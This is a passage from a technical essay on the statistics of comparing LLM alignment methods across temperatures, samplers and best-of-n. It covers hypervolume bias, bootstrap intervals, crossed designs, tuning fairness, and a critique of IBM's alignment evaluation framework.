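Corvelo Benz and colleagues gave both models in each comparison the same kind of sampler, but shared draws also work when the samplers differ. A sampler at temperature $T$ can pick the token with the highest $\log p_i(t)/T+U_{i,t}$, and top-p sampling can use the same rule after removing the excluded tokens. For example, if a model refuses with probability 0.6 at temperature 1, it refuses with probability 0.69 at temperature 0.5. Sharing the draws between the two temperatures cuts the variance of the difference from 0.45 to 0.08. GenARM, PARM and a sampling version of MOD can also use shared draws because they produce next-token probabilities.

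Greedy decoding doesn't use random numbers, so coupling it with a sampled method has no effect. With best-of-n, the experimenter can share one candidate's draws with the other method, but the reward model often selects a different candidate. Suppose a model gives a good response 60% of the time and a perfect selector chooses among four of its responses. Coupling one of those four with a single response from the same model reduces the variance of the difference by only about 12%. Two methods that both use best-of-n could share draws candidate by candidate, which should work better.

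Setting the same random seed is enough when both procedures use random numbers in the same order. It fails if one procedure draws several candidates per token, because the two procedures then use different random numbers at the same position. Tying each random number to a candidate, a position and a token avoids this. The methods also need a common vocabulary, which methods built on the same base model usually have. These extensions follow from the algorithm, but they still need testing on alignment methods.

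### Errors from fixed choices

If a study uses one temperature, one judge and one training run per method, its error includes the effects of those choices, and adding prompts doesn't average them out. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measures such effects. In a simulation based on 4,676 pairs of chatbot responses, it computes conventional 95% intervals from one judge and one judging prompt. With 100 pairs, these intervals covered the average over all judges and judging prompts about as often as they should. With 2,000 pairs, they covered it only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result for one particular setup.

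The same applies when someone compares two methods at a single temperature but makes a claim about temperatures in general. Let $\sigma_I^2$ be the variance of the true gap between the methods across generation procedures. With $G$ procedures, the variance of the average gap is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_I^2}{G}+\frac{\sigma_P^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_G^2}{mkG}$$

Here $\sigma_P^2$ and $\sigma_G^2$ are the prompt and generation variances of the gap. Suppose the true gap varies across procedures with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the study has a standard error of 3 points. A conventional interval from one procedure then covers the average gap about 83% of the time. With a hundred times as many prompts, the standard error falls to 0.3 points and coverage falls to about 15%.

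This error disappears if the claim is only about the temperature tested. Messing treats temperature like a drug dose, which the experimenter chooses rather than draws at random from a population. On that view, reporting the gap at each temperature is better than relying on one average with an interval.

In Messing's safety data, the judges' temperature had a negligible effect. Three language-model judges assessed 141 fixed responses from four models to 36 prompts, using different judging prompts and temperatures. Generation temperature did not vary between assessments of the same response, so the result doesn't show how it affects safety. Messing also varied the temperature of models answering multiple-choice questions, but the other components explained almost all of the variation. Models choose from four options on that test, so it is a poor guide to open-ended answers.

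The choice of judge mattered far more. Overall differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the mean safety score, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Messing projects that using three judges with three prompts each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of one judge with one prompt. Increasing this to five prompts and eight repetitions would cut the error by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost of one judge with one prompt.

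The random seed used in training can also shift a model's answers to many prompts in the same direction, so the variance formula for independent responses doesn't apply. Wang found that pairs of models trained with different seeds showed significant differences more often than expected on one benchmark and less often on another, so the size of the effect is hard to guess without several runs.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *EvoPref*, used evolutionary search to train a 7-billion-parameter model for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. They compared this method with others over 30 independent runs, which is unusually thorough. It covered a median of 82.5% of preference categories, against 70.0% for ORPO. Its median score on a standard test of preferences was 75.5%, against ORPO's 75.0%. This difference was statistically significant, but with so many runs even a tiny gap can be significant.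 Repeating training also doesn't show whether the gap would hold on other prompts. During the search, they generated every response at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9, so all 30 runs share one generation procedure.

Trying several setups and reporting only the best adds another error. If $K$ setups are equally good and their scores vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the best score exceeds the true value by an average of $\sigma$ times the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws. Messing uses this formula for developers who submit many versions of a model and publish the top score. Hypervolume is similarly inflated, even when the experimenter reports every result.

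### Why noise inflates hypervolume

Hypervolume, the area a front covers, is biased upwards, or at best unbiased, if the errors in the safety and helpfulness scores average zero and are independent of each other. With the safety scores held fixed, the area is made up of thin strips, one for each level of safety. The length of each strip is the highest helpfulness score among the outcomes that are at least that safe. Noise that averages zero can raise the average of a maximum but can't lower it. The same argument applies to noise in the safety scores.

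Suppose a method ignores the preference vector completely. Every outcome is truly (5, 5), and from a reference point of (0, 0) the area is 25. Let the measured helpfulness scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the safety scores have none. The expected maximum of three standard normal draws is 0.85, and of eleven it is 1.59. The expected hypervolume is then

$$5\,(5+0.5\times0.85)\approx27.1$$

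with three preference vectors and about 29.0 with eleven. The method appears to gain 7% when the experimenter merely tests it more often. Errors of the same size in the safety scores would roughly double the bias.

Only errors that differ between outcomes matter here. If all preference vectors use the same prompts, an unusually easy set raises every outcome together and doesn't affect which one looks best. Generating more responses per prompt reduces the remaining noise and therefore the bias. Mean inner product doesn't have this bias, because it averages over all outcomes without selecting any.

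The bias also depends on how the outcomes are spaced along the front. When they are far apart relative to the noise, their order rarely changes and the bias is small. The bias is largest when they are tightly clustered, so a method that barely responds to the preference vector can gain the most. If Lin and colleagues sampled their responses, this may partly explain why GenARM, whose outcomes clustered, ranked higher on hypervolume than on mean inner product.

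Researchers in other kinds of optimisation know this problem well. *KNN-Averaging for Noisy Multi-objective Optimisation* (2021) shows a set of apparently best solutions whose measured values lie well beyond the true front. After repeated measurement, some of them turn out to be worse than others in the set on every objective. *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement* (2021) shows a search that mistakes lucky measurements for real progress and ends with a front whose solutions are clumped together. Branke (2023), in *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise*, adds that a person choosing from a noisy front may pick an outcome that only looks best. A score based on the true values of all the outcomes would not account for that mistake.

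One remedy is to use half of the prompts to decide which preference vectors belong on the front, and the other half to measure the area. In the example above, the outcome that looked best on the first half would have an expected helpfulness of 5 on the second, and the expected area would be the correct 25. However, each half is noisier than the whole set, and selecting on the first half may pick the wrong outcomes.

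### Intervals for a front

*Pessimistic Off-Policy Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023) proves that if all scores lie between 0 and 1, the error in hypervolume is at most the sum of the errors in every score of every policy. This bound can give a valid interval, but a very wide one. With 11 preference vectors, two objectives and an error of up to 0.02 in each score, the bound is 0.44, while the hypervolume itself can be at most 1.

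The bootstrap usually gives a more useful interval. It estimates how much a result would vary with other prompts by resampling the existing ones. Miller considers it unnecessary for simple averages, where the formulas above are enough, but recommends keeping it for more complicated quantities, and hypervolume is one of these. To compare two fronts, the experimenter would:

1. Draw $m$ prompts at random from the original $m$, allowing repeats.
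2. For each prompt drawn, take all its responses and scores under both methods and every preference vector.
3. Recompute both fronts and the difference in hypervolume, with the same reference point each time.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and look at the spread of the differences.

Resampling each prompt together with all its results, across methods and preference vectors, preserves the pairing between methods and the shared errors along each front. Resampling prompts separately for each preference vector would make the outcomes look more independent than they are. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly resamples whole questions with all their paraphrases, because answers to different wordings of one question are related. Applying this approach to preference vectors is a natural extension, but it is not an established protocol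 for alignment methods.

Resampling doesn't remove the upward bias in hypervolume. It adds noise to scores that are already noisy, so the resampled hypervolumes tend to be larger on average than the measured one. The excess is a rough estimate of the bias, which the experimenter can subtract. The biases of two methods cancel only if their fronts have similar noise and spacing. The resampling interval also omits variation from training runs and from any other choice the experimenter held fixed.

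Attainment surfaces, a tool from evolutionary optimisation, show how trade-off curves vary across repeated training runs without reducing each curve to a single number. A run attains a point if at least one of its outcomes is at least as good as that point on both objectives. The median attainment surface is the boundary of the region that at least half of the runs attain.

Suppose three runs of one method produce these fronts:

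- (5, 1) and (1, 5)
- (3, 3)
- (4, 2) and (2, 4)

All three runs attain (1, 1), two attain (2, 2) and one attains (3, 3), so (2, 2) is inside the median surface and (3, 3) is outside it. Surfaces for other fractions of the runs show how reliably the method reaches each trade-off. Pooling the outcomes of all the runs into one front would hide how reliable the method is and make it look better than any single run.

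To test whether two methods attain different regions, the experimenter can find the point where the share of runs attaining it differs most between the methods, then repeatedly shuffle the method labels among the runs and see how often a difference at least that large appears. With three runs per method, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so a one-sided test can't give a p-value below 5%. With five runs per method, there are 252 ways.

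### Testing for dominance on both objectives

To claim that one method is both safer and more helpful, a test of each advantage must succeed. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of wrongly making the combined claim is at most 5%, because at least one part of a false combined claim is false, and the test of that part would have to succeed by mistake. The two tests therefore need no further correction. Requiring both to succeed does reduce sensitivity. If each test would detect a real advantage 80% of the time and the two are independent, both succeed only 64% of the time.

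Claims about whole fronts are harder to establish. Method A's front dominates method B's if, for every outcome of B, some outcome of A is better on both objectives. Picking A's best match for each outcome and testing it on the same data would again bias the comparison towards A, so the experimenter can choose the matches on half of the prompts and test them on the other half. A must then test better on both objectives for every outcome on B's front, so a claim of dominance will usually require a large sample or a wide margin.

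Janiak and colleagues' published results for DPO and PPO allow a rough version of the test for two single outcomes. At temperature 1, DPO's rate of answering harmful requests was 6.9 points lower than PPO's (standard error about 1.9), and its rate of refusing harmless ones was 3.0 points lower (standard error about 0.9). Both differences exceed the 1.645 standard errors that a one-sided 5% test requires, so DPO is better on both outcomes.

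At temperature 0.1, DPO was again safer, but PPO's rate of wrongful refusals was 1.3 points lower, about twice the standard error. The gap in wrongful refusals therefore changed by 4.3 points between the two temperatures, with a standard error of about 1.1. A change that large is hard to attribute to chance in the prompts or the responses. These calculations assume one response per request and ignore pairing. Accounting for pairing would probably make the standard errors smaller. The calculations can't show whether the change would recur if the models were retrained.

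## Designing and validating a comparison across generation procedures

Janiak and colleagues ran every method at two temperatures, which revealed that PPO drops off the Pareto front at temperature 1. A crossed design extends this approach to more generation procedures. No accepted protocol for comparing alignment methods uses such a design. The protocol below combines steps that researchers have tested separately, mostly on other problems, with some that nobody seems to have tried.

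### The question and the permitted procedures

An experimenter might want to know any of these things:

- Which method produces the best weights? Every method then needs to run under the same procedures. The answer may differ from one procedure to another, since, as Balashankar and colleagues point out, weights tuned for single samples may not suit best-of-n.
- Which complete system is best? Each method keeps its own procedure, and the experimenter matches the systems on a budget.
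- Which method is best under one deployed setting? A company that always serves its model at temperature 0.7 can run that setting alone and ignore a reversal under greedy decoding.

The next step is to list what each method permits. The table assumes that the same reward model does all the selecting.

| Method | Greedy | Temperature 0.7 | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | Yes | Yes | Yes |
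| MOD | Yes | Only as a sampling variant | Only as a sampling variant |
| GenARM, PARM | Yes | Yes, applied after the guidance | Yes |
| Best-of-4 | Selection has no effect | Yes, for the candidates | Becomes best-of-16 |

The last cell is best-of-16 because its method already picks the best of four, and picking the best of four such winners is the same as picking the best of sixteen. A study that added best-of-4 to every method would therefore choose this method's output from sixteen candidates while labeling it best-of-4.

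### Equal tuning

A method can outperform others because its developers tried more settings for it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, examined this problem in an earlier paper that reported that min-p sampling beat other samplers. Min-p keeps only tokens whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's. In that paper's tests with a language-model judge, the developers had tried about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p, and ten times as many as for plain temperature sampling.

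Schaeffer and colleagues ran a much larger sweep on school mathematics problems, covering 31 temperatures, six values of each sampler's own parameter (plain sampling has none) and three random seeds. For each sampler, they drew N settings at random and recorded the best score, repeated this 150 times, and plotted the average best score against N. At equal N, min-p scored about the same as the other samplers. In a second sweep with a different prompt format, it did better on 2 of 12 models. The two sweeps took about 6,000 hours on A100 graphics processors.

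Extra tuning can raise a method's score in two ways. First, trying more settings makes it more likely that one will score well by chance. If all settings are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the best of 20 settings will score about 2.6 points higher on average than the best of 2. Scoring the chosen setting on fresh prompts removes this error. Second, a longer search finds settings that are actually better, so the comparison is fair only if all methods get equal tuning effort.

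Equal effort can mean trying the same number of settings or using the same compute. Guided methods need no retraining when their strength changes, so the same compute covers far more settings. The safest approach is to publish the curve of best score against number of settings tried, as Schaeffer and colleagues did, so readers can compare the methods at equal numbers of settings or equal compute.

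The experimenter must also choose whether to tune each method once or separately for each generation procedure. Separate tuning shows what a method can achieve under each procedure, while tuning once shows how well its settings carry over. Tuning once is closer to what happens when someone downloads a model and changes the temperature.

### Running and reporting the cells

Each combination of alignment method and generation procedure is a cell. All cells should use the same prompts, length limit and scorers, and the scorers should not have guided any of the methods. For each cell, the experimenter should report the safety and helpfulness scores, with standard errors, at every preference vector, as well as the share of harmless requests refused and the share of responses that hit the length limit. These results should come before any average across procedures, because an average can hide a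 failure in one cell.

Messing describes a multiple-choice test in which one of five prompt wordings left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses ended before reaching an answer. The choice of prompt explained 2.7% of the variance in average accuracy when that wording was excluded, but would have explained 70% if it had been included and the unfinished responses counted as wrong. A tight length limit could similarly distort an alignment comparison by cutting off responses from a method that tends to produce long ones.

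Small crossed designs already exist in neighbouring areas. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) tested three frontier models under each of four scaffolds, from a plain chatbot set-up to a prompt that asked the model to help users check its answers. That prompt raised one model's score for such help to the maximum and had no measurable effect on another's. With 180 observations in total, or 15 per cell if the design was balanced, the study could detect only large interactions.

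Messing reanalysed a larger case, Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models on command-line tasks. The data cover 22,198 trials of 17 models under six harnesses, the programs that supply a model's instructions and tools. The interaction between model and harness had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The published error bars separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard, but none once Messing included variation between harnesses. Neither study varied the sampling procedure, but both found interactions large enough to matter when models have similar scores.

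### Summaries that name different winners

The scores in this table are invented. Each is the percentage of responses that are both safe and helpful.

| Method | Greedy | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | Best-of-4 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 | 76 | 62 | 84 | 75.0 | 62 |
| B | 72 | 71 | 70 | 75 | 72.0 | 70 |
| C | 66 | 68 | 66 | 90 | 72.5 | 66 |
| D | 70 | 69 | 64 | 74 | 69.3 | 64 |

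A has the highest average score, and B has the highest worst-case score. C has the highest single score, so it would win a comparison of complete systems if cost didn't matter. B beats D under every procedure, but no method beats all the others under every procedure.

The average depends on which procedures are included. Without greedy decoding, C has a higher average than A (74.7 versus 74.0), but adding another low temperature would favour A. An average is therefore easiest to defend when its weights reflect how often people use each procedure. The worst case doesn't require weights, but a single extreme setting can determine it.

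To measure the interaction, let $s_{mg}$ be the score of method $m$ under procedure $g$, and subtract what the averages predict:

$$I_{mg}=s_{mg}-\bar s_{m\cdot}-\bar s_{\cdot g}+\bar s$$

The bars denote averages over procedures, over methods and over all cells. If every method gained the same amount from each change of procedure, all these values would be zero. In the table, A scores 6.3 points below the prediction at temperature 1, and C scores 8.9 points above it under best-of-4. The root mean square of all 16 values is 4.0 points, twice the standard deviation of the methods' averages (2.0 points). A method's average is therefore a weak predictor of how it will compare under any one procedure. Sampling error adds to the measured interaction. If each cell had an independent standard error of 2 points, subtracting that noise would reduce the root mean square to 3.7 points.

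When each cell holds a whole trade-off curve, the score could be the curve's hypervolume. The reference point must be the same in every cell, since changing it between procedures could create a spurious interaction.

A claim that one method is better in every setting needs a test in each setting. The original min-p paper claimed that min-p scored higher than top-p "across all settings", but it pooled the settings and ran one test, which can only support a claim about the average. The pooled data also included a condition with top-p at 0.1, a poor choice that the developers replaced with 0.9 in a later study.

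Schaeffer and colleagues separated the comparisons by temperature, baseline sampler and measure. Min-p was significantly better in 5 of 12 comparisons at the 5% level, and in only one after they corrected for the number of tests. They also used an intersection-union test, which supports the claim that min-p is better throughout only if every comparison is significant. The largest p-value was 0.378, so the test did not support that claim.

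This test loses more sensitivity than the earlier test on two objectives. Two objectives and four procedures give eight comparisons, and if each has the same 80% chance of success, there is only a 17% chance that all eight succeed. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that two methods are equal.

### Rankings that allow "not comparable"

Ranking methods by their average or worst-case results puts them all in a single order, even when one method is safer and another is more helpful. Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025) tested an alternative in *Towards Better Open-Ended Text Generation*. They compared 354 combinations of six models and 59 decoding settings, using more than 1.8 million generated texts. They scored each text on three automatic measures: coherence, diversity and perplexity (how unpredictable the text is to a language model). On a given prompt, one combination beats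 another if it does better on at least one measure and worse on none.

They first fitted an extended Bradley–Terry model, which gives each combination $i$ a strength $\pi_i$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ to

$$\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j+\nu\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j}}$$

where $\nu$ controls how often neither wins. Two strengths are almost never exactly equal, so the model puts all the combinations in order even when the measures conflict on most prompts.

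The alternative treats the results on each prompt as a partial order, a list of which combinations beat which, with gaps allowed. It then looks for the most central partial order. A partial order lies between several others if it contains every relation they all share and only relations that appear in at least one of them. For example, if A beats B on one prompt and B beats A on another, the order that leaves A and B unranked lies between the two, because they share no relation. The depth of an order, which measures how central it is, is roughly the probability that it lies between randomly drawn sets of observed orders.

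Garces Arias and colleagues calculated the depths of orders among the top four combinations in the Bradley–Terry ranking, using 1,314 prompts from Wikipedia articles. The deepest order, with a depth of 0.977, was the one in which none of the four beats any other. The Bradley–Terry ranking thus suggests differences among these four that the results on individual prompts mostly do not support.

The dominance rule makes this result more likely, though. Across all 354 combinations, very few pairs showed clear dominance, because an advantage on one measure usually came with a disadvantage on another. "Not comparable" can therefore mean that the measures conflict, even when a user would have a strong preference. The depth calculation's worst-case computing time also grows exponentially, so it was applied to only four combinations.

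Each prompt could give a partial order of the alignment methods based on safety and helpfulness, and depth could be calculated separately for each generation procedure and preference vector. If the deepest order ranked B above D under every procedure, that would be stronger evidence for B than a higher average. This application is untested.

### Empty cells

Some cells will stay empty, because a guided decoder provides no alignment without its guide. Averaging each method over only its filled cells would be misleading. For example, if method C in the invented table could run only under best-of-4, its average would be 90, compared with 75 for A.

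One option is to compare methods only under the generation procedures they share. This isolates the effect of the weights but leaves out some methods. Another is to compare complete systems, which includes every method but doesn't show whether an advantage comes from the weights or the decoder.

An experimenter can also distil the decoder by training a model on its outputs, so that the model imitates them under ordinary sampling. Berdoz and colleagues use responses from their guided decoder, AAD, as training data for further rounds of DPO, and the resulting model improves under standard decoding. For best-of-n, the usual reason for distillation is to reduce computation. *Faster WIND* (2024) describes sampling n responses per request as computationally demanding and notes that distillation approximates the best-of-n policy.

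*BOND* (2024) derives the exact distribution that the distilled model should match. If no two responses have the same reward, best-of-n returns response $y$ with probability

$$p_{\le}(y)^n-p_{<}(y)^n$$

where $p_{\le}(y)$ is the chance that one response from the original model scores no higher than $y$, and $p_<(y)$ the chance that it scores strictly lower. Take the earlier example of a model that gives a harmful answer 30% of the time, a refusal 60% and a helpful reply 10%, in order of increasing reward. Best-of-4 returns these 0.8%, 64.8% and 34.4% of the time.

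A perfect distillation of best-of-4 would have the same percentages at temperature 1. Under greedy decoding it would always refuse, as the original model does, so the benefit of best-of-4 would disappear. The distilled model's result under greedy decoding is valid for its new weights, but it doesn't measure how well best-of-4 works as people use it.

Distillation also affects the comparison by giving the method extra training, and any loss of quality might come from poor imitation. The experimenter should therefore compare the distilled model at temperature 1 with the original decoder before using it to fill other cells, and label it as a separate method. Huang and colleagues distinguish distillation from inference-aware training, which prepares a model for use with a procedure such as best-of-n. Inference-aware training doesn't solve the problem of empty cells, because the model still depends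 on its procedure.

### What the design costs

A design with 4 methods, 11 preference vectors, 4 procedures, 500 prompts and 3 responses per prompt produces 4 × 11 × 4 × 500 × 3 = 264,000 final responses. If the procedures are those in the invented table, best-of-4 needs four candidates for each of its 66,000 final responses, which raises the total number generated to 462,000.

Guided decoding can make generation slow. At the speeds reported in *Common-agency Games*, PARM would take 11 days to generate 66,000 responses one at a time, and CAGE would take 51 days. Processing prompts in batches would shorten both times.

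The next table applies several cuts one after another, starting with those that lose the least information.

| Design | Final responses | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 264,000 | 462,000 |
| One response per prompt under greedy decoding | 220,000 | 418,000 |
| Best-of-4 candidates also serve as the samples at T = 1 | 220,000 | 352,000 |
| 5 preference vectors instead of 11 | 100,000 | 160,000 |
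| One response per prompt everywhere | 40,000 | 60,000 |

The first two cuts lose almost no information, because repeated greedy responses are nearly identical and best-of-4 already draws its candidates at temperature 1. Five preference vectors still cover both ends and the middle of the curve, but they can miss detail and lower the hypervolume. All methods must therefore use the same five. The final cut, from three responses to one, is the riskiest. In the earlier example where most of the noise came from generation, it raises the standard error of a score from 1.5 to 2.2 points.

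If the design has to shrink, the generation procedures should be cut last, since a claim across procedures depends on them. Messing recommends running a small crossed pilot before the full design to find where the variation lies. In one of his tests, a pilot led to the same broad recommendations as a run eight times as large. For this comparison, a pilot with three preference vectors, 100 prompts and two responses per prompt would produce 9,600 final responses, under 4% of the full design.

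### Tests with known answers

Before trusting the protocol's rankings, the experimenter can try it on cases where the correct result is known.

Two copies of the same model should tie. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) tests this on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of responses. Its researchers submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, a gap well within chance given error bars of about 21 points either way. But four other models ranked between them, so a reader who looked only at the ranks would have seen a difference.

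An alignment study can check its error bars without extra generation by randomly splitting one method's repeated responses into two groups and comparing them as if they came from two methods. If the error bars are right, about 5% of such comparisons should be significant at the 5% level. The two groups must use independent random draws, because with shared draws the same weights would produce the same text, and the groups would tie even if the error bars were wrong.

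A change of decoder alone should not count as a change of method, even though it can transform the results. Garces Arias and colleagues developed a single quality score and applied it to text from GPT2-XL, a small model from 2019. One text generated with moderate contrastive search (a procedure that penalises repetition) scored 86.69, while the human-written continuation scored 87.33. With extreme settings, the same model produced nonsense that scored 0.02. In a list of complete systems, the two GPT2-XL results would look as if they came from very different models.

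A harder version of the test builds the decoding change into the model's weights. In a model whose final layer produces the logits directly, doubling that layer's output has the same effect as halving the temperature. Greedy decoding gives the same text before and after, but the altered model at temperature 1 behaves like the original at 0.5. Someone who compared the two only at temperature 1 might conclude that the altered model is better aligned. Testing at several temperatures reveals the change, because the altered model's scores at each temperature match the original's at half that temperature. Alignment training that mostly makes a model more confident would produce a similar pattern. Nobody seems to have run this test on alignment methods.

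*The Alignment Tax* (2026) tested one aligned model, Qwen3-14B, under several decoders, sampling ten answers to each of 200 questions with each setting. All ten answers fell into one cluster of similar wording on 28.5% of questions at temperature 1, 30.0% at temperature 0.7, 30.0% with top-p 0.95, and 33.5% with top-p 0.9. The paper concludes that the repetition comes from the learned distribution and that alternative decoding can't undo it. But all three alternatives to temperature 1 narrow the sampling, so none of them would be expected to add variety. A temperature above 1 would have been a better test. Attributing the repetition to alignment would also require running the unaligned model with the same decoder settings.

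A comparison should give higher safety scores to models with more safety training. To test this, an experimenter could save a model at five points during safety training and check that its score rises under each generation procedure. However, longer training does not always make a model better, as the earlier results with Pythia showed, so a wrong order might be caused by the training rather than the comparison.

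A mixture avoids this problem by answering with the safer of two models on a randomly chosen 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of requests. Its expected safety score must rise in equal steps under every procedure, whatever effect the training had. This tests the scoring, the error bars and any summary built on them, but it can't show that the scorer measures safety correctly. Neither version appears in the published comparisons of alignment methods discussed here.

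Finally, a ranking should predict how the methods rank under a procedure left out of the design. In the invented table, the methods' averages over three procedures are used to predict their order under the fourth. Leaving out each procedure in turn gives 24 predictions about which of two methods does better, and 12 are right, which is no better than guessing. The claim that A is generally best would therefore fail this test, even though A has the highest average.

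Published results allow only weak versions of this test. In the experiment by Janiak and colleagues, the ranking at temperature 0.1 predicted the ranking at temperature 1 for unfamiliar harmful requests but not for wrongful refusals. The experiment used two temperatures, so it can test only one prediction in each direction.

### IBM's comparison across kinds of method

*A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (Azmat, Abbas and colleagues, 2025), from IBM Research, is the closest attempt at a common comparison. It compares fine-tuned models, models given worked examples in the prompt, and aligners, which are separate models that rewrite a response after generation. It measures how well each detects harm, how good its corrections are, how much time and memory it uses, and how safe its output is, including under attack.

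For the quality test, three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters generated the original responses. Three aligners and two fine-tuned models each corrected the responses from all three base models, and the same panel of three judges compared each correction with the original. The safety test used 313 forbidden requests and scored responses from 0 (safe) to 1 (most harmful).

| Aligner | Win rate over original, BeaverTails | Harm, Llama base | Harm, Mistral base | Harm, Granite base |
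|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.305 | 0.390 | 0.446 |
| w2s-aligner | 95.0% | 0.055 | 0.026 | 0.079 |
| ethical-aligner | 63.3% | 0.098 | 0.102 | 0.057 |
| granite-aligner | 99.6% | 0.113 | 0.142 | 0.212 |

IBM's own granite-aligner has the highest win rate but leaves the most harm with every base model. It rewrites only the responses it flags as harmful, and in the detection test it caught 67% of the harmful ones. The win rates probably cover only the responses it rewrote, since an unchanged response can't beat itself. If so, they measure the quality of its corrections but not the harm it missed. When the requests were written in a simple letter-substitution cipher, its harm scores were the same or nearly the same as those of the uncorrected models.

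The methods also differ in other ways. Granite-aligner has 2 billion parameters and the other correctors have 7 or 8 billion, which, as Azmat and colleagues acknowledge, gives it an obvious advantage in speed and memory. Its peak memory was about 13 gigabytes, too little to also hold an 8-billion-parameter base model at the usual precision, so the memory figures seem to leave out the base model, although a user needs both the base model and the aligner. The models also come from different developers and were trained on different data. In the detection test, Azmat and colleagues optimised the prompts for the base and fine-tuned models but kept the aligners' original templates.

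In the quality test, the fine-tuned models edit another model's response instead of writing their own, so the test doesn't compare fine-tuning with correction. The safety test includes fine-tuned models as a separate method, and the results vary by model. Fine-tuning lowered harm to 0.020 for Llama and 0.025 for Granite but raised it from 0.390 to 0.665 for Mistral. Mistral's harm may have risen partly because the fine-tuned model follows instructions better. Because each company used its own training, these results can't show how fine-tuning in general compares with aligners.

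The language-model judges chose the response that was free of harm, so a refusal could win without being helpful. A second panel, made up of reward models, gave lower win rates and may have given helpfulness more weight. The framework doesn't measure helpfulness separately or vary the preference between safety and helpfulness, so it can't be used to plot a safety–helpfulness curve.

The paper's main text doesn't report the temperature, sampling rule or length limit for either the original responses or the corrections, and it doesn't test different settings. To separate the effects of the methods from the effects of these settings, an experimenter could fine-tune one base model and train an aligner from the same model on the same preference data. The fine-tuned model would generate answers with greedy decoding and with sampling at temperature 1. The aligner would need four test conditions,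 because the base model's response and the aligner's correction can each use either setting.
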